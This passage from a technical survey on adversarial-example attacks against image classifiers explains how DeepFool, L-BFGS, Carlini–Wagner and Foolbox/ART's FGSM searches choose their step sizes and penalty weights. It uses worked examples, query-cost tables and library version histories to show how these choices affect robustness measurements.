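A poor value for any of these settings usually does less harm than a poor ε, because DeepFool still computes the main quantity, the distance to jump, from the classifier. Some users have nevertheless added settings. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (2025) applies DeepFool to a detector of false signals in vehicle networks. It keeps the overshoot of 0.02 but limits the size of the gradient and multiplies each jump by a scaling factor. These changes are meant to prevent overly large jumps, a particular concern in recurrent networks, which process signals in sequence. The user therefore has to choose part of the step size again.

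Users must also decide what to do when DeepFool fails. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to track the distance from images to the decision boundary during training. When it failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again until it succeeded. They found that in ordinary training the average distance rose in the first epoch and then declined while accuracy was still improving, and that adversarial training largely prevented the decline. However, each distance is only an upper bound, and DeepFool's error differs greatly between networks. If the error also changes as a network trains, the attack may cause some of the trend. The same caution applies to *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), which still uses DeepFool to measure what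 it calls worst-case robustness.

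## Searching over a penalty weight: L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner (2013–2016)

DeepFool stops as soon as the prediction changes, and it has no step that moves the perturbed image back towards the original. Another family of attacks minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a measure of how far the classifier is from misclassifying the image. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) turned the idea into a much stronger attack. The user no longer chooses ε, but the attack has to search for the weight c in the sum.

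### A penalty in place of a constraint

Gradient methods can't handle the condition that the prediction must change, because the predicted class jumps from one label to another and has no useful gradient. A penalty method replaces the condition with a term that is positive while the classifier still gives the original label and zero once it gives a different one:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · penalty(x + δ)

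On the ellipse from the earlier sections, the penalty can be the score f where f is positive and zero elsewhere. Starting from (2, 2), the sum has its minimum at these points:

| c | Minimum of the sum | Score f | Distance from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.818, 1.429) | 7.47 | 0.600 |
| 0.2 | (1.667, 1.111) | 3.72 | 0.949 |
| 0.4 | (1.429, 0.769) | 0.41 | 1.357 |
| 0.443 | (1.386, 0.721) | 0 | 1.419 |
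| 1 | (1.386, 0.721) | 0 | 1.419 |

If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the minimum falls short of the boundary. For c of about 0.443 or more, the minimum is the true nearest boundary point, at a distance of 1.419, compared with 1.446 for DeepFool before its overshoot.

In this table a large c does no harm, but the table assumes that the attack minimises the sum exactly. Gradient descent moves in steps, and c multiplies the gradient of the penalty. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.01, the first step lands on (1.6, 0.4), inside the ellipse but 1.649 away from the input, 16% farther than necessary. With c = 100, it lands on (−2, −14), far outside the ellipse on the other side. Later steps can correct some of this, but Carlini and Wagner found that on a real network a large c makes the first steps greedy, meaning that they reduce the penalty as fast as possible regardless of distance.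 This often leads to a worse solution.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the smallest sufficient c is 2f(x) / ‖w‖₂². An input with twice the score needs twice the c, and a network with logits ten times larger needs a c ten times smaller, so no single value suits every image or every model. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 their attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, or about 0.0005 to 32. Adversarially trained models often needed larger values than ordinary ones.

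Carlini and Wagner chose the smallest penalty weight c for which the attack succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of the best they found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues put the weight on the other term. For a chosen wrong label t, they minimised

c · |δ| + L(x + δ, t), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where L is the classifier's loss. Here a larger c means a smaller perturbation, so the closest adversarial example belongs to the largest c that still produces the label t. (They wrote that they looked for the minimum c, which fits the opposite convention.) A line search tried different values of c, and for each one an optimiser called L-BFGS solved the problem. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the function from its recent gradients, and the version they used keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. They noted that the method would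 be exact if the loss were convex, which a neural network's loss is not.

Szegedy and colleagues found a close adversarial example for every image they tried. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the average root-mean-square distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel on a 0–1 scale. The examples also fooled networks that the attack had not used, a property called transferability. Examples made for a small network trained on half of MNIST fooled a network of a different shape trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. When the perturbations were enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, these rates rose to 98% and 43%.

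The method was too slow for training, because every adversarial example required its own constrained optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues said this was why adversarial training had not been practical before FGSM.

### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the sum and tested its parts separately. They began with the penalty, comparing seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST instances. The best was the difference between logits. For a target label t it is

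penalty(x′) = max(largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the penalty reaches zero once class t has the largest logit. In the first section's example, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the penalty for targeting the third class is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. For an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, the penalty is the original class's logit minus the largest other logit, here 1.0. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the wrong class's logit leads by κ.

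With randomly chosen target classes, the cross-entropy loss that Szegedy and colleagues had used produced perturbations 25% larger than the logit difference did. The difference between probabilities did worse still and succeeded only 44% of the time. Carlini and Wagner explain that a confident classifier's loss is almost flat near the original image, with an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, but has a gradient of about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to move the attack away from the original image is therefore roughly 500,000 times too large when the attack reaches the boundary. Logits change almost linearly between the two points, so one value of c can work throughout.

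Next, the pixels have to stay valid. The attack replaces the altered image x′ with a new variable w:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1, and the optimiser can change w freely without clipping. A pixel of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0, and raising w to 1 moves the pixel to 0.88. Compared with this method, clipping each pixel after every step gave distances about 2% shorter with the logit difference, while building the clipping into the penalty gave distances 18% longer.

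The inner loop then minimises the sum over w for a fixed c. Carlini and Wagner tried gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that scales each variable's step by its recent gradients. All three reached equally good solutions, but Adam was much faster. They ran it for 10,000 steps, although in 92% of cases it came within 5% of its optimum in the first 1,000. To avoid poor local minima, the attack can also start from several random points near the image.

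The outer loop searches for c. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes a slightly simplified version of this search for the ART library. It doubles c until the inner loop finds an adversarial example, and then moves c back towards the largest value that failed. On the ellipse, the inner loop would fail at the first six values of c, from 0.01 to 0.32. It would then succeed at 0.64 and 0.48, and fail at 0.40. The attack returns the closest adversarial example found at any value of c.

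Finally, Carlini and Wagner rounded the pixels to 8-bit values. Their perturbations were so small that rounding could make the attack fail. When it did, they used a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again.

### Other norms

The ℓ∞ norm does not work well in the sum, because its gradient affects only the pixel with the largest change. Gradient descent reduces that change, another pixel then has the largest change, and the attack can oscillate between them. To avoid this, Carlini and Wagner penalised every change above a threshold τ and lowered τ by 10% whenever all the changes fell below it. Their ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack, fixes the pixel that contributes least at its original value, and repeats until the ℓ2 attack no longer finds an adversarial example.

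A penalty also works for distances that are not norms. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) lists attacks that use measures of perceived colour difference and image similarity in the same kind of sum. DeepFool's formulas are harder to adapt to such distances because they depend on the geometry of a particular norm.

### Results in 2016

All three attacks succeeded on every image in Carlini and Wagner's tests. For the closest wrong class, the average ℓ2 distances were:

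| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner figure comes from attacking all nine wrong classes and keeping the best result, so it took far more computation than DeepFool's single run.

The new attack's advantage was smaller in ℓ∞. For the closest class on CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM with a searched ε had an average distance of 0.0078, slightly better than the new attack's 0.0092. Single-step FGSM did badly at reaching a particular class. Even with a search over ε, it succeeded on 42% of MNIST images for a random target and on none for the hardest target.

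Carlini–Wagner's advantage over DeepFool did not hold everywhere. Rony and colleagues also attacked an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, where DeepFool's median distance was 0.27 and Carlini–Wagner's was 0.40, although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. The reversal may be due to the two teams' different implementations. The 2016 result still held on MNIST, since DeepFool failed on about a quarter of the images there.

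### Defensive distillation

The new attacks mainly targeted defensive distillation, a defence that had reduced the success rate of an earlier attack from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also worked against FGSM.

Defensive distillation trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, for example 100, before the softmax. The probabilities from this network become the training labels for a second network of the same shape, which is trained with the same division. Training this way makes the second network's logits about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed for use. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. As a result, the softmax gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the other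 probabilities and the gradient often round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. When the gradient is zero, FGSM and the L-BFGS attack have no direction to follow, which is an example of gradient masking.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made the earlier attack, which changes a few pixels at a time, work again with three changes. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities instead of the logits, and changed the rule for selecting pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of the images. The ℓ2 attack did not need the division by T because its penalty uses the logits directly, so the softmax can't flatten it, and the search over c can compensate for their scale. DeepFool fails if it uses the probabilities, but if it uses the logits, its jump does not depend on their scale.

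The three new attacks fooled the distilled networks on every image. With random targets, distillation raised the average ℓ2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence added almost nothing. That fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but even 0.60 is a small change to an image. On MNIST they also varied the distillation temperature T from 1 to 100 and found no relation between T and the distance (correlation −0.05), while the older attack failed more often as T increased.

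They also broke the defence without using its gradients. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network with a large κ, so that it misclassified the examples with high confidence, and then ran the same examples through the distilled network. Nearly all of them transferred at κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks.

### What the search costs

By default, Foolbox runs up to 9 searches over c with up to 10,000 steps each, or 90,000 steps per image. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so the maximum is 180,000 queries, 90 times the limit that Cinà and colleagues later set in their benchmark. Early stopping reduces the actual number. Rony and colleagues used the same number of searches and steps in their 2018 tests and counted an average of 54,007 gradient computations on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet. The ImageNet run took more than 35 hours for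 1,000 images. DeepFool needed 41 gradients per image on ImageNet.

They also tested the attack with only 100 steps, after tuning the learning rate and c for each dataset. With one fixed c, the average ImageNet distance rose from 0.47 to 0.99. Splitting the 100 steps into four searches of 25 steps each gave a distance of 1.58. When the target was the hardest class on MNIST, the version with a fixed c succeeded on only 31.7% of the images, compared with 100% for the full search. Their own attack, DDN, doesn't use c, so it avoids the computation needed to search for it.

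### What the user still chooses

The attack finds c for each image, and with it the size of the perturbation. The user still sets Adam's learning rate (the step size), the number of steps, the number of searches and the starting value of c. The defaults vary widely between libraries, although papers usually report the attack under one name. Foolbox uses a learning rate of 0.01 and starts at c = 0.001. MindSpore's MindArmour library runs 5 searches of 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.005, and the ARES library from THU-ML, a research group at Tsinghua University, runs 4 searches of 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.2. Both start at c = 0.01. The maximum number of steps is 90,000 in Foolbox, 5,000 in MindArmour and 800 in ARES.

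ART also partly automates the choice of step size. It replaces Adam with gradient descent that repeatedly halves or doubles its step, though the user still sets the initial step size and the limits on halving and doubling.

The starting c and the number of searches also limit how large c can become. Under ART's doubling rule, nine searches that begin at 0.001 can only reach 0.256. The attack would fail on an image that needs a c of 32, and an evaluation would count that image as robust. This matters for experiments like those in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025), which vary the attack's strength by changing the number of searches from 3 to 11.

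Some users skip the search and fix c. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions this as a way to speed up the attack, and the experiments in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) use c = 0.5 for every image, with a learning rate of 0.001 and 200 steps. If an image needs a larger c, more steps will not help, because the minimum of the sum lies on the wrong side of the boundary.

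## FGSM as a search for the smallest step: Foolbox and ART (2017–2020)

Searching over FGSM's ε takes much less computation than searching over the Carlini–Wagner attack's c, where each value can take thousands of gradient steps. The gradient at the original image does not depend on ε, so an attacker can compute it once and try larger and larger steps in the same direction until one fools the classifier. Foolbox, a Python library that Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge released at the University of Tübingen in 2017, ran this search by default in its version of FGSM. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) offered it as an option. In 2020 the third version of Foolbox had users choose ε instead.

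### The case for the minimum perturbation

Rauber and colleagues built Foolbox on the view that the minimum perturbation is the most comparable measure of robustness. Their robustness measure R, which Szegedy and colleagues first used, is the average size of the minimum perturbation over many inputs. The user picks the distance measure and the criterion for what counts as adversarial. By default, any wrong class counts. A stricter criterion requires the original class to drop out of the model's k most likely classes, which never takes a smaller perturbation than ordinary misclassification.

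The paper does not argue for this view at length, but an example shows the reasoning. Suppose one group reports a robust accuracy of 60% at 4/255 and another reports 45% for its own model at 8/255. A reader cannot tell from these numbers which model is more robust. If both groups publish minimum perturbations instead, the reader can compare the models at any threshold.

Nobody can compute the true minimum for a large network, so Rauber and colleagues recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each input. If one attack finds a distance of 0.05, another finds 0.03 and a third finds nothing, the estimate is 0.03. A fourth attack can lower this estimate but never raise it. But the estimates for two models are comparable only if the attacks overestimate both by about the same factor, and DeepFool's results on networks with and without pooling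 layers show that this condition can fail badly.

In 2017, many attacks were hard to run because the code for most was either unavailable or tied to one machine learning framework, and implementations of the same attack differed in their details. Foolbox provided reference implementations of more than 15 attacks that worked with PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and several other frameworks. Each attack tunes some of its own hyperparameters to find the smallest perturbation.

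In the paper's example, Foolbox's FGSM implementation looks for the smallest step size that makes the input adversarial, so "there is no need to specify hyperparameters for attacks like FGSM". The claim is weaker for attacks with several hyperparameters, because Foolbox tunes only some of them to save computation.

Foolbox also searches without gradients, by adding noise to an image, blurring it or reducing its contrast, and looking for the smallest amount that changes the prediction. A user can then compare how far the image has to move in the gradient direction and in a random direction, using the same distance measure.

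### One gradient and up to 1,000 step sizes

If the classifier already gets the unaltered image wrong, Foolbox does not run the attack and records a distance of 0, as Foolbox's *FAQ* explains. Otherwise it computes the gradient of the loss at x, takes the sign of each entry and tries

x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))

with a small ε. If the prediction stays the same, it increases ε and tries again, and it returns the first image that the classifier gets wrong.

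According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documentation for version 2, the search by default tries 1,000 step sizes up to a maximum of 1, and the user can change both numbers or supply a list of step sizes. The version 1 page has the same defaults. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the values of ε are 0.001, 0.002 and so on. A larger maximum would make no difference on such images, because a step of 1 already pushes every pixel with a non-zero gradient to pure black or pure white, and clipping would cancel anything beyond that.

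Computing the gradient takes two queries, and testing each step size takes one more forward pass. An image that the classifier first gets wrong at ε = 0.03 therefore takes 32 queries, and an image on which every step size fails takes 1,002.

The answer exceeds the smallest successful ε by at most the grid spacing, 0.001, provided that the classifier doesn't change its prediction and change it back between two neighbouring values. This is about a quarter of 1/255, the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record. The relative error can still be large for a very fragile model. An image with a smallest successful ε of 0.0003 would get a distance of 0.001 on an evenly spaced grid, more than three times the true value. The developers worked on this problem early, improving FGSM in version 0.12.4 so that it could handle smaller values of ε, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox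 Native*, a collection of the library's release notes.

On the linear classifier from the first section, where ε* is 0.2, the search succeeds at 0.201 after 201 forward passes, while DeepFool's formula gives the distance in one step. Unlike the formula, the search runs the classifier on every candidate, so curvature cannot make it stop short of the boundary or overshoot by more than one grid step.

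Foolbox versions 1 and 2 measured distance by default as mean squared error, not in the ℓ∞ norm. If no entry of the gradient is zero and no pixel reaches its limit, FGSM changes every pixel by ε, so the mean squared error is ε² and a step of 0.03 is reported as 0.0009. A user who compared that figure with the conventional ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, would think the model more than thirty times as fragile as it is.

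### The search on the ellipse

On the ellipse, with f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, FGSM moves the input (2, 2) to (2 − ε, 2 − ε), where

f = 5(2 − ε)² − 4

This is negative when 2 − ε lies between −0.894 and 0.894. FGSM therefore succeeds only if ε lies between 1.106 and 2.894.

The coordinates in this example have no limits, so the default maximum of 1 would be too low and every step size would fail. With a maximum of 4, the 1,000 values are 0.004 apart. The first 276 fail and the next one, 1.108, succeeds. The true ℓ∞ minimum is 1.106, and a finer grid comes as close to it as the user likes. Other ways of choosing ε do worse or fail:

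| Choice of ε | Values tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | fails |
| Fixed at 3 | 3 | fails |
| Grid with spacing 0.004 | 0.004, 0.008, …, 1.108 | succeeds at 1.108 |
| Grid with spacing 1 | 1, 2 | succeeds at 2 |
| Grid with spacing 3 | 3, 6, 9, … | never succeeds |
| Binary search from 1 | 1, 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125, … | approaches 1.106 |
| Binary search from 4 | 4, 8, 16, … | never succeeds |

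The successful interval is 1.789 wide, so a grid with a smaller spacing always has a point inside it. But a grid with a spacing of 1 returns a distance 81% larger than necessary.

The binary search in the table doubles ε after each failure until it finds a value that works. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that succeeded. Starting from 1, it needs two tries to find a success and ten more to narrow the answer down to 0.001, for a total of 12 forward passes, compared with 277 for the grid. But it works only if every ε above the smallest successful one also succeeds. Starting from 4, the step is already too long, but the search still doubles ε after each failure and moves further from the values that work.

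FGSM can succeed at a small budget and fail at a larger one because it always uses the whole budget in one step. The minimum perturbation doesn't have this problem, since any perturbation that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen that a real network can behave like the ellipse. A grid that starts near zero is therefore safer, and Foolbox used one for FGSM.

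### Iterative attacks

An iterative attack has three settings (the budget, the step size and the number of iterations), and a grid search over all three would take too long. The 2017 Foolbox paper describes an iterative FGSM with no separate budget, for which Foolbox tunes only the step size. Foolbox 1.2.0 replaced this with new implementations of the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), the attack of Kurakin and colleagues, and projected gradient descent (PGD), a similar attack that often starts from a random point within the budget.

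Foolbox 2 starts BIM with a budget of 0.3, a step size of 0.05 and 10 iterations, and PGD with the same budget, a step size of 0.01 and 40 iterations. It then runs a binary search, with 20 steps by default, over the budget and the step size together. The step size stays at 1/6 of the budget for BIM and 1/30 for PGD.

Holding the ratio of step size to budget constant makes an attack with a small budget a scaled-down copy of one with a large budget. If the step size stayed at 0.05 while the budget fell to 0.03, the first step would overshoot the budget, and BIM would become single-step FGSM with some extra clipping. Scaling the two together avoids this, but it fixes the ratio and the number of iterations. BIM's ten steps of ε/6 let a pixel travel a total distance of 1.67ε. A pixel that reaches one limit after six steps would need twelve more to reach the opposite limit, and only four remain.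 PGD's 40 steps of ε/30 allow a total distance of only 1.33ε. If the gradient at the original image moves a pixel in the wrong direction and reverses late in the run, the run can end before the pixel reaches the right value.

Each iteration takes at least one forward and one backward pass, and checking the last point takes one more forward pass. The table lists the maximum number of queries each attack needs per image at these settings, and includes the Carlini–Wagner attack from the previous section for comparison.

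| Attack | Work per image | Most queries |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one ε | one gradient, one check | 3 |
| FGSM, searched | one gradient, up to 1,000 checks | 1,002 |
| BIM, one ε | 10 iterations | 21 |
| BIM, searched | 20 runs of 10 iterations | 420 |
| PGD, searched | 20 runs of 40 iterations | 1,620 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 9 searches of 10,000 steps | 180,000 |

The maximum for FGSM is higher than for BIM because FGSM uses a grid search and BIM a binary search. In practice FGSM usually takes less computation, since the grid search stops at the first success and small perturbations fool most undefended models. By default, an iterative run also stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example, so successful runs in the binary search take less computation than the table shows.

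Small steps also make the binary search more reliable. On the ellipse, a single step of 4 jumps over the target. BIM with a budget of 4 takes steps of 0.667, goes through (1.333, 1.333) to (0.667, 0.667), where f = −1.78, and stops there with a perturbation of 1.333, a third of the budget. The binary search then lowers the budget and approaches 1.106. With a starting budget of 18, however, each step is 3, and the attack jumps from (2, 2) to (−1, −1), where f is still positive. The gradient there points back toward (2, 2), so the attack alternates between the two points until its iterations run out. A larger budget makes the steps even longer.

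Foolbox's starting values are large for image attacks. BIM's first step of 0.05 is about 13/255, more than the entire perturbation budget conventionally used for CIFAR-10. If the first run succeeds, the search tries smaller values. Foolbox keeps the smallest adversarial perturbation it has found, even if later runs fail.

### The version in ART

ART's ordinary FGSM has a fixed ε. Nicolae and colleagues also describe an extension that looks for the minimum perturbation, for which the user has to choose a spacing, ε_step, and a limit, ε_max. It tries ε = ε_step, 2ε_step, 3ε_step and so on, returns the first success, and reports a failure once the next value would exceed ε_max. Foolbox uses the same kind of grid but doesn't require the user to choose the spacing and limit. The gradient is the same for every ε, so one gradient evaluation is enough here too.

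The attack now has two hyperparameters, ε_step and ε_max, instead of the single ε. This is still an improvement, because a mistake in either one usually does less harm than a mistake in ε. If ε_step is too small, the search takes longer, and if it is somewhat too large, the distances come out slightly too long. Only an ε_step wider than the successful interval, such as 3 on the ellipse, makes the attack miss a perturbation it could have found.

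ART also applies the method to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, where the perturbation is ε·∇L/‖∇L‖ₚ and follows the gradient rather than its sign. For the linear classifier above, with a score of 1.2 and w = (3, −1, 2), the ℓ2 search ends at 0.321, the true minimum. The ℓ1 search ends at 0.514, while the minimum is 0.4. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest weight, but ART changes all three pixels in proportion to their weights, so its result stays 29% above the minimum however fine the grid is.

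For untargeted attacks, ART by default increases the loss on the model's predicted class. Nicolae and colleagues advise against supplying the true label because of label leaking, in which a model trained on examples made with the true label infers that label from the perturbation.

### What a distance for each image gives

Suppose a searched attack returns ℓ∞ distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 for five images that the model originally classifies correctly. At a budget of 4/255, or 0.0157, the attack succeeds only on the image with a distance of 0.01, so robust accuracy is 80%. At 8/255, or 0.0314, it also succeeds on the images at 0.02 and 0.03, and robust accuracy drops to 40%. The same distances give a robust accuracy of 20% at 16/255, or 0.0627, without another run.

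Producing the full list sometimes takes more computation than checking individual budgets. With a spacing of 0.001, searched FGSM needs 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 forward passes for the five images, plus two queries per image for the gradient, or 210 in total. Checking only the two budgets takes 20 queries if the user computes the gradient once. For BIM, a search of 20 steps takes as much computation as checking 20 separate budgets. The search is therefore useful when a researcher wants the whole robustness–perturbation curve, or when there is no agreed budget. For a single agreed budget, most of the search is unnecessary, and Foolbox 1.5.0 added a threshold that stops an attack once its perturbation is small enough.

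The list also gives more information than Foolbox's own summary measure, the average distance R, which is 0.04 for the five images. A second model with a distance of exactly 0.04 for every image has the same R, but its robust accuracy is 100% at 8/255 and zero at 16/255, compared with 40% and 20% for the first model. Which model is more robust depends on the budget, and R does not show this. ART's summary measure, empirical robustness, divides the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averages only over the images on which the attack succeeded.

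A coarse grid rounds the distances in the list up. Suppose the five distances are the true minima along the gradient's sign. If a user of ART sets ε_step to 0.02, the recorded distances become 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10, provided that the slightly longer steps still succeed. Robust accuracy then appears to be 100% at 4/255 and 60% at 8/255. Foolbox's grid is twenty times finer, but rounding can still change the result near a budget. An image with a distance of 0.0311 falls within 8/255, but the grid records 0.032, just outside it.

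A larger error can come from the attack itself. Each of the five distances FGSM found is only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the model. If a stronger attack found a perturbation of 0.03 for the image at 0.05, robust accuracy at 8/255 would fall from 40% to 20%. Searching over ε removes the error from a badly chosen ε, but not the error from using FGSM.

### What the search leaves fixed

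FGSM computes the direction of the step once, at the original image. On the ellipse this direction was right, but a different starting point shows how completely it can fail. Take the input (3, 0.1), where f = 5.04. The gradient is (6, 0.8), so FGSM lowers both coordinates by the same amount. The second coordinate is almost zero already, and lowering it by more than 0.2 makes it larger in size than it was at the start. The score along this path is

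f = 5ε² − 6.8ε + 5.04

which is never less than 2.73. No value of ε works, and neither a fine grid nor a clever search can help. Yet the minimum perturbation is only 1, since lowering the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 0.1 reaches the boundary at (2, 0). BIM recomputes the gradient after every step, so its second coordinate moves back and forth around zero while the first falls steadily. With steps of ε/6 and 10 iterations, it succeeds at a budget of about 1.005.

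Foolbox 1 and 2 record an infinite distance when an attack fails, whether or not the input is robust. An evaluation that used only searched FGSM would therefore count (3, 0.1) as robust at every budget.

Small rotations of the direction add less to the perturbation's size but are more common. Foolbox's Gradient Attack performs the same search along the gradient instead of its sign. From (2, 2) it reaches the ellipse after an ℓ2 distance of 1.474, about 4% more than the minimum.

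The loss also affects the direction. With cross-entropy, the gradient is the sum of the differences ∇f_k − ∇f_y over the wrong classes k, each weighted by the model's probability for k. In the DeepFool example with logits of 5, 4 and 2, the probabilities are about 0.26 for A and 0.035 for B, although the boundary with B is closer. The weighted differences have lengths of 0.13 and 0.11, so FGSM moves partly towards each class rather than directly towards one. A different loss, such as the logit difference that Carlini and Wagner preferred, would change the signs for some pixels and therefore the distance.

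FGSM is less sensitive than gradient descent to an almost flat loss. The sign of 0.00000001 is the same as the sign of 1, so a confident model's tiny gradient does not shorten the step unless it rounds to zero.

The remaining fixed choices are the grid's spacing and upper limit and, for iterative attacks, the number of iterations, the ratio of step size to budget and the starting point. "No need to specify hyperparameters" is accurate in that the user doesn't have to enter these values, but somebody still chose them, and a user who never sees them is unlikely to report them. The choices matter little for FGSM, because a spacing of 0.001 is fine enough for most purposes and an upper limit of 1 excludes nothing. They matter more for BIM and PGD, where the number of iterations determines how thoroughly the attack searches each budget.

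### Why the version belongs in the report

If the settings are inside the library, two studies that both report "FGSM, Foolbox, default settings" may have run different attacks. Rauber and colleagues therefore asked users to report the Foolbox version, the input samples, the attacks, any non-default hyperparameters, the criterion and the distance measure with their results.

They also adapted the usual MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH numbering of software versions to this purpose. The first number changes when new code breaks programs written for the old version, the second when the developers add features or alter something that can affect benchmark results, and the third for bug fixes that can't affect them. Robustness results are comparable only if they come from the same MAJOR.MINOR version. Nicolae and colleagues make the same request for ART.

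The release notes list many changes that could alter published results. Version 0.9.0 corrected how gradients pass through image preprocessing. Version 1.2.0 replaced the iterative attacks, 2.3.0 corrected the hyperparameters of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and 2.4.0 corrected an error in the gradients for PyTorch models that had affected DeepFool when it attacked several images at once. The same model could therefore seem more or less robust when tested with version 2.4 than with version 2.2.

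The numbering did not always follow the 2017 rule. Version 3.3.2 introduced a form of PGD meant to use the Adam optimiser, but a bug kept it from using Adam until version 3.3.3 fixed it. That fix can change results, but only the last part of the version number changed. Reporting the full version number is therefore safer than reporting only its first two parts.

### Foolbox 3 hands ε back

The developers rewrote Foolbox for version 3, released in 2020, and Ecosyste.ms lists performance as the aim. Versions 1 and 2 did their own calculations in NumPy, a general numerical library for Python. All the attacks now run directly in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX and process many images at once. According to the project's description in Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native*, the new version is much faster than the first two.

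The version 3 rewrite of Foolbox removed FGSM's search. In version 2's introductory example, a user creates the attack and calls it with only images and labels. In version 3, Foolbox lists a single setting for FGSM itself, whether to start from a random point, and the caller supplies ε. The release notes do not explain this change. The README of the prototype, *foolbox-native*, warns users that the older Foolbox looked for the smallest perturbation and guaranteed that the images it returned were adversarial, whereas the new code guarantees neither, so users have to check the images themselves.

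The caller can pass several values of ε in one call. The standard example from Rauber and colleagues runs PGD with eight values between 0 and 1. Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks* specifies that an attack returns the raw images, the images clipped to each budget, and a table of successes with one row for each ε and one column for each image. Foolbox's *Examples* computes robust accuracy from that table as one minus the share of successes in each row. For the five images above and budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, an attack that succeeds whenever the budget allows it would have one success in the first row and three in the second, so robust accuracy would again be 80% and 40%. The table shows that the smallest successful perturbations for two images lie between the budgets, but it doesn't give their exact sizes.

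Single-step FGSM can also fail at one ε after succeeding at a smaller one. On the ellipse, it fails at ε = 1, succeeds at 2 and fails at 3. The row for ε = 3 therefore makes the input look robust at that budget, although a perturbation of size 2 fools the classifier. Robust accuracy can then appear to rise with ε, which is impossible for the true value. The correction is to count an image as broken at a budget if FGSM succeeded there or at any smaller ε in the list. Foolbox 1 and 2 did not need this, because they stopped at the first success and recorded its distance.

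A user who wants the old behaviour can pass 1,000 values of ε and keep the smallest one that works for each image. Running FGSM separately at each value takes up to 3,000 queries per image, compared with 1,002 for the old search, because every run recomputes the same gradient.

Iterative attacks changed in a similar way. The binary search is gone, and the step size is now a fraction of whatever ε the caller supplies. This keeps the constant ratio from the earlier versions but not always its value:

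| Setting | Foolbox 2 | Foolbox 3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM: ε | searched, up to 1,000 values | supplied by the caller |
| BIM: ε | searched, 20 steps | supplied by the caller |
| BIM: step size | ε/6 | ε/5 |
| BIM: iterations | 10 | 10 |
| PGD: step size | ε/30 | ε/30 |
| PGD: iterations | 40 | 40 |
| PGD: random start | off | on |

A script that runs "PGD" starts from the original image in Foolbox 2, where PGD with a random start was a separate attack with its own name, but from a random point in Foolbox 3.

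Foolbox 3 kept the minimum perturbation as a measure. DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and several later minimum-norm attacks still choose the size of the perturbation for each image. Some simple attacks also kept a search. Contrast reduction, for instance, has a version with a fixed size, one with a 15-step binary search and one that tries 1,000 values in order. The binary search is much faster and more precise, but the grid is safer if the prediction changes more than once as the contrast falls. FGSM no longer has a built-in search, so users have to write their own.

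## When a failed search looks like robustness (2017–2022)

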